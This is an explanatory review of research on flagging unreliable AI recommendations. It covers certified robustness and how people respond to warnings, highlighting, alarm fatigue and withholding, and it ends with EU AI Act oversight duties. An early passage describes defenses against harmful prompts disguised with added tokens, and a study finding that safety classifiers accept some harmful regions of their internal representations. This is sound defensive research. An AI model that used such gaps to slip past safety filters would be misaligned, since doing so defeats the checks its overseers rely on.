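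A third approach, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the results. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses it to provide proofs of robustness for any classifier. Smoothing needs hundreds or thousands of runs per input, and the noise can hide what the detector is meant to find. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) warns that this can happen with defects in manufactured goods.

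For language models, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) presents a method proven to catch harmful prompts disguised with extra text up to a set length, provided its filter recognizes the original prompt. The method removes possible additions and runs the filter on each shortened version, one of which will be the original. Checking for up to 20 extra tokens at the end takes 21 runs, while checking for up to three anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751. Each run also adds another chance of a false alarm.

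The threshold can determine whether a proof covers anything. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), the average size of change covered by the proof for a prompt detector was 1.64 on the paper's scale with a threshold of 0.000046, but zero with a threshold of 0.1. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used formal methods to look for weaknesses in safety classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every classifier accepted some regions that should count as harmful. These regions are in the models' internal representations, so finding one does not by itself identify a prompt that would get through.

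## What people do when a case is flagged

A detector can flag the right case and still prevent no harm, because people may ignore the flag. They can also overreact and reject a correct recommendation. In the apartment study, a message that the researchers placed by hand moved people's estimates away from a price that was almost certainly too high. Experiments with other warnings and tasks have had mixed results.

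### Unusual cases without a warning

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether people notice unusual cases themselves and trust the recommender less on them. If they did, warnings would be unnecessary. With a model's help, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or guessed people's professions from short biographies. Some cases resembled the model's training data and others were out-of-distribution (OOD). Younger defendants, for example, are OOD for a model trained only on older ones.

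On OOD cases, people judging defendants agreed with the model less often and were less likely to accept its wrong predictions. With the biographies, they agreed with it more often. People's sense of when to doubt a model therefore depends on the task and can be the reverse of what it should be. Even with defendants, the benefit was small. On OOD cases, people with the model occasionally did better than the model alone, but only slightly.

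Someone who notices an unusual case also has to decide how far to depart from the model's prediction. DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied this in *Warnings and Endorsements* by having people adjust a model's predictions. For example, if the predictions are 10 too low for ordinary cases and 50 too low for unusual ones, someone who adds 30 every time is always off by 20.

The researchers call this "naïve" adjusting, and an online experiment confirmed that people do it. Participants who received a mix of ordinary and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than participants who received only one kind. People who saw only unusual cases did much better, so the difficulty was in treating the two kinds differently rather than in the unusual cases themselves.

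### Warnings and endorsements

In a second experiment, DiSorbo and colleagues either added a warning to cases whose features made them outliers, added an "endorsement" to ordinary cases, or did both. This is the closest test so far of the proposal from the apartment study.

| Messages | Average reduction in distance from the best prediction | Remaining error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
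| Endorsements only | 28% | 14.4 |
| Warnings only | 35% | 13 |
| Both | 49% | 10.2 |

*Reductions from *Warnings and Endorsements*. The last column applies them to the illustrative error of 20.*

These results are stronger evidence than those from the apartment study, because the researchers could measure how close people came to the best prediction, which was impossible with invented apartments.

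The added effect of endorsements is surprising, because if every unusual case carries a warning, people can infer that the other cases are ordinary. Participants either did not make this inference or did not act on it fully, so it may help to display a message when the detector finds nothing unusual. But whenever the detector misses an unusual case, the system will then display a false endorsement.

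A third experiment included "fringeliers", the researchers' term for cases with features just outside the range of the training data. If the largest apartment in the training data has 2,000 square feet, one with 2,010 is technically an outlier, but the model is probably about as accurate on both. A warning could lead people to adjust far too much. DiSorbo and colleagues report that warnings and endorsements still worked with these cases included.

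That experiment tests an exaggerated warning, not a wrong one. An outlier without a warning would be a harder test. Range checks would miss some outliers in practice because they examine one feature at a time, so they would pass the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms.

### Alerts about chest X-rays

Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, studied doctors who used a model's suggestions to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They tested alerts about unusual X-rays only in interviews and surveys, then ran a larger experiment on alerts about the model's confidence. The experiment therefore does not show whether a novelty detector would help.

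Eight physicians took part in the interviews, four of them radiologists. The unusual X-rays looked like those of children, which can cause errors in a model trained on adults. All four non-radiologists wanted alerts about these X-rays, but only one radiologist did. Four of the eight physicians said the alert led them to disregard the model's suggestion. One complained of a model "making an excuse for itself", and another said the confidence figure already gave them all the information they needed. The three physicians who knew most about AI liked these alerts best.

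Disregarding the suggestion was not always right, because the researchers included alerts on X-rays that the model classified correctly as well as incorrectly. An alert could correctly mark an X-ray as unusual and still make a doctor distrust a correct suggestion, just as a novelty detector flags the gibbon that a classifier correctly labels "ape".

In the experiment, 33 radiologists each judged nine X-rays with alerts for very high or low confidence and nine without. They rated each X-ray, saw the model's suggestion, and rated it again. The alerts had no significant effect on how far the radiologists moved toward the right answer, whether the model was right or wrong.

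Radensky and colleagues offer several explanations. Participants saw the model's confidence in both conditions, and the flagged values were extreme, such as 51% or 99%, so an alert added little. The X-rays were also easy, which left few mistakes for an alert to prevent. The researchers had kept only X-rays on which five experts agreed, and participants' first answers were right on about seven of the eight X-rays where the model's confidence was extreme.

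The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit on harder cases, because each radiologist saw so few cases. They saw one X-ray with an alert and one without for each combination of confidence (high or low) and suggestion (right or wrong).

An earlier experiment by Suresh and colleagues, which Radensky and colleagues cite, gives some support for providing information about novelty. Participants who learned about a model's training data were less likely to follow its wrong recommendations on abnormal images, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

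### Highlighting doubtful answers

With language models, a flag can mark only the doubtful part of an answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* by having people choose between pairs of SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length.

The first experiment had no highlighting. In one comparison, the language model tended to give the wrong cargo space, and 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people who used an ordinary search engine. Nobody who received a wrong answer tried to check it with another query. The model's users rated their results as reliable as the search engine's users rated theirs.

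The second experiment had 120 participants, all of whom used a language model. For two of the three groups, the system colored each measurement in the model's answers red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and green if the probability was higher.

| Highlighting | Correct choices on the hard comparison |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

*Results from Spatharioti and colleagues.*

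Highlighting roughly doubled accuracy because it led more people to check. Among those who began by asking the model to compare the two SUVs directly, 15 of 31 people with highlighting sent a useful follow-up query on the hard comparison, compared with at most 2 of 19 without it. About half of the people with highlighting still asked nothing further, even with doubtful figures in red.

Checking was also unusually easy because the researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison. A person who asked again would usually get the right figures. An ordinary language model might repeat its mistake, for example if it had learned the wrong opening year for a bridge.

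*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) found much less benefit when people had no such easy check. The 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice about equally often.

One group saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. Another saw the same disclaimer on every answer, with a reminder to verify the information. A third saw the model's reasoning without its final answer.

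| Presentation of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |

*Logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice, calculated from the results of Bo and colleagues.*

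Highlighting made people follow bad advice less often. They also seemed to follow good advice less often, though that change was not statistically significant. The ratio between the two rates did not improve significantly either, so there is little evidence that highlighting helped people tell good advice from bad. It may mainly have made them trust the model less. In the group with highlighting, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

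The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio, with a *p*-value of 0.04. But this is weak evidence because it is one of 36 comparisons in the paper's main table, which compares each of the three groups with the unchanged version on 12 measures. The improvement also did not appear in the bean task. It would be surprising if an identical message on every answer helped people pick out the bad ones, unless it made them think harder about each answer.

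### Why the results differ

Flags seem to help most when they provide information that people lack and can act on. The SUV shoppers had no other sign that a figure was doubtful, and they could settle the question with another query. The radiologists already had the confidence figure and their own reading of the X-ray. On the logic questions, a highlighted word gave people a reason to doubt the answer, but to check it they had to solve the problem themselves, and their first answers had been right only 36% of the time.

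Experts are better able to correct a flagged recommendation, but they are also more likely to have noticed the problem already. This would explain why the radiologists in the interviews had less use for alerts about unusual X-rays than the other physicians did. Experts may still need flags in harder cases, because the X-rays in the experiment were easy.

The content of a message also matters. The red message in the apartment study named the odd combination of rooms, so people knew what to reconsider. A highlighted word in an answer from GPT-4o shows only that the model gave that word a low probability. This may be because a correct statement could be phrased in several ways, and the model may also give a false statement a high probability.

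*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested another kind of explanation, which told people how well a model performed on particular groups of cases. In experiments with 225 people on fake reviews, satellite images and birds, these descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the model's failures and by increasing their reliance on the model where it was more accurate. A detector could attach a similar description to each flag, such as the model's past error rate on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

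*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. The experiment did not test detector flags, but its results suggest that a flag should come with something people can check.

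### Whether the flags could be wrong

Real detectors miss cases and raise false alarms, but in most of these experiments the researchers made sure the flags were correct, or at least controlled them closely.

| Task | Reason for the flag | Mistakes in the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting predictions | Outlying feature values | None by design, though some outliers were marginal |
| X-rays, interviews | Researchers chose childlike X-rays | None about novelty, but some flagged suggestions were correct |
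| X-rays, experiment | Very high or low confidence | Half of each kind of alert was misleading by design |
| Choosing SUVs | Low probability of a measurement | Possible, but researchers arranged the main error |
| Logic and beans | Low probability of a word | Possible, but not counted |

*Flags in the experiments of DiSorbo, Radensky, Spatharioti, Bo and their colleagues.*

None of these flags came from a separately trained detector with known rates of misses and false alarms. The SUV and GPT-4o experiments came closest because their highlights depended on real probabilities from a language model. But Spatharioti and colleagues controlled when the model would have the true measurements, and Bo and colleagues adjusted some highlights by hand to make them easier to read.

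The design of the X-ray experiment makes its lack of benefit less surprising. In each set of nine X-rays, the model was right on all five with ordinary confidence, but on only one of the two with low confidence and one of the two with high confidence. The model was therefore more likely than usual to be wrong when an alert reported high confidence. Balancing right and wrong suggestions in this way let the researchers measure responses to each separately, but it also meant that nobody could have improved much overall by trusting the alerts.

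Wrong flags can do harm. *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, a study of labels on news stories, found that incorrect labels from an AI system can mislead people. This is only indirect evidence about detectors, because the labels were about news stories rather than a recommender's advice. Flags that are always right give an upper estimate of how much a warning can help, and a detector that makes mistakes is likely to help less.

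### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many unfounded warnings may learn to ignore them, which researchers call **alarm fatigue**. Bo and colleagues worry that their own disclaimer might lose its effect in this way over months of use. Radensky and colleagues list alarm fatigue among the difficulties of using AI in healthcare, where doctors are also short of time.

Short experiments cannot measure how people respond to alerts after seeing many false ones. Participants in the apartment study saw two warnings, and those comparing SUVs had only one task designed to produce a serious error. A doctor might see dozens of alerts a week for years. If most have been false, it is reasonable to pay less attention to the next one, so the share of alerts that doctors dismiss doesn't by itself show that they are careless. A study also has to count how many of the dismissed alerts were correct.

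Fatigue can change which of two thresholds is better. In the earlier example, the lax threshold caught 95% of bad cases and the strict one 60%, but a much larger share of the lax threshold's flags were false alarms. Suppose people act on a random 30% of flags from the lax threshold and a random 90% from the strict one. They would then act on 0.95 × 0.3 = 29% of bad cases with the lax threshold and 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% with the strict one, so the strict threshold would prevent more harm.

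The response rates in this example are invented. A developer would have to measure the real rates in use, and they will probably depend on how much work each flag creates. Three physicians interviewed by Radensky and colleagues said that at least one kind of alert had slowed them down.

### Errors without a flag

A detector might also make people less careful with the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose a recommender makes 100 errors, and people without a detector catch 30 of them. A developer then adds a detector that flags 20 of the errors, and people catch 16 of those. If they remain as careful as before with the other 80, they catch 24 more, for a total of 40. If they instead trust every unflagged recommendation, they catch only the 16, which is fewer than they caught without the detector. In that case, if they respond to flags at the same rate, the detector would have to flag at least 38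 of the 100 errors for people to catch more than the original 30.

None of the experiments described here directly tested whether knowing that a detector is checking recommendations changes how people respond to wrong ones it doesn't flag. A fair test would give two groups the same wrong recommendations without flags, and tell only one group that a detector was checking them. Existing evidence is about related effects.

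*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts online made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. An endorsement could have the same effect, and so could a missing warning if people interpret it as an endorsement. Some physicians in the X-ray interviews worried about this, and one said the high-confidence alert was "almost biasing me". In the later experiment, however, high-confidence alerts on wrong suggestions had no significant effect on radiologists.

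The SUV experiment gives a little evidence in the other direction. On an easier comparison, where the model was usually right, 5 of 24 people with highlighting still sent a useful follow-up query after asking for a direct comparison. People with highlighting were also more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources. The colors may have reminded people that any answer could be wrong. But the researchers arranged the hard comparison so that the model's errors would usually be highlighted in red, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when a false figure is highlighted in green.

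### Warning compared with withholding

A system can avoid some of these problems by withholding flagged recommendations. The person then can't anchor on a bad number, as people who had a model may have done with the two-bathroom apartment.

Withholding flagged recommendations also removes good ones. At the lax threshold, 16% of flags are right, so 84% of flagged recommendations are sound. If the person alone is right 80% of the time on these cases, withholding gives slightly worse results than accepting every recommendation. At the strict threshold, 45% of flagged recommendations are sound, so the same person does much better alone. These comparisons treat every recommendation that should not be trusted as wrong, which is a simplification. A warning could do better than either withholding or accepting every flagged recommendation, but only if people can tell which ones to keep.

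Research on radiologists suggests that people often combine their own judgment with a model's poorly. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the summary of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues, who found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to account for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and a model both base their judgments on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had noticed different things. The paper concludes that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to assign most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person with the AI's help.

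This conclusion favors deferring flagged cases to people who don't see the recommendation. It also implies letting the model decide many of the other cases alone, which a hospital may not want or be allowed to do. The 2026 paper by Agarwal and colleagues offers a method for choosing which cases to automate and when to show people a prediction. The method is based on experiments instead of a full theory of how people decide.

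Users disagree about whether they want a suggestion when the model is less reliable than usual. Of the six physicians Radensky and colleagues asked, two did not want one, and four still wanted one in at least some situations.

One version that Bo and colleagues tested is a compromise between warning and withholding. It left out the final answer, so people had to work out the recommendation from the model's reasoning. In the bean task, the share who moved at all toward bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved toward good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. The ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first answer was nearly twice as high for these participants as for those who saw the advice unchanged.

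A system can also show the recommendation only after the person has made an initial judgment. In the third apartment experiment, which used this order, seeing the coefficients no longer put people at a disadvantage. Making an initial judgment takes more time, so a system might require it only for flagged cases.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for unexpected behavior, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A separate detector could help them do several of these things, but the article does not require one.

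These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Vicente and Matute (2026) argue in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that current laws rely heavily on human oversight without defining what makes it adequate. Their experiments show why awareness of possible errors may not be enough. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI system gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but was wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells.

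In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants were told beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong. By the second half of the assisted task, they made fewer errors on the ten misleading samples than those who weren't told. The uninformed participants still followed the system's bad advice, even though they later estimated its error rate at 22%, reasonably close to the true rate of 17%.

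In the third experiment, a general warning about AI errors gave some protection against the system's bias, but people who sorted the samples with the AI system still made more errors than people who sorted them without it. A general warning doesn't identify the cases that need attention. A flag on the samples with 40% dark cells would have done so.
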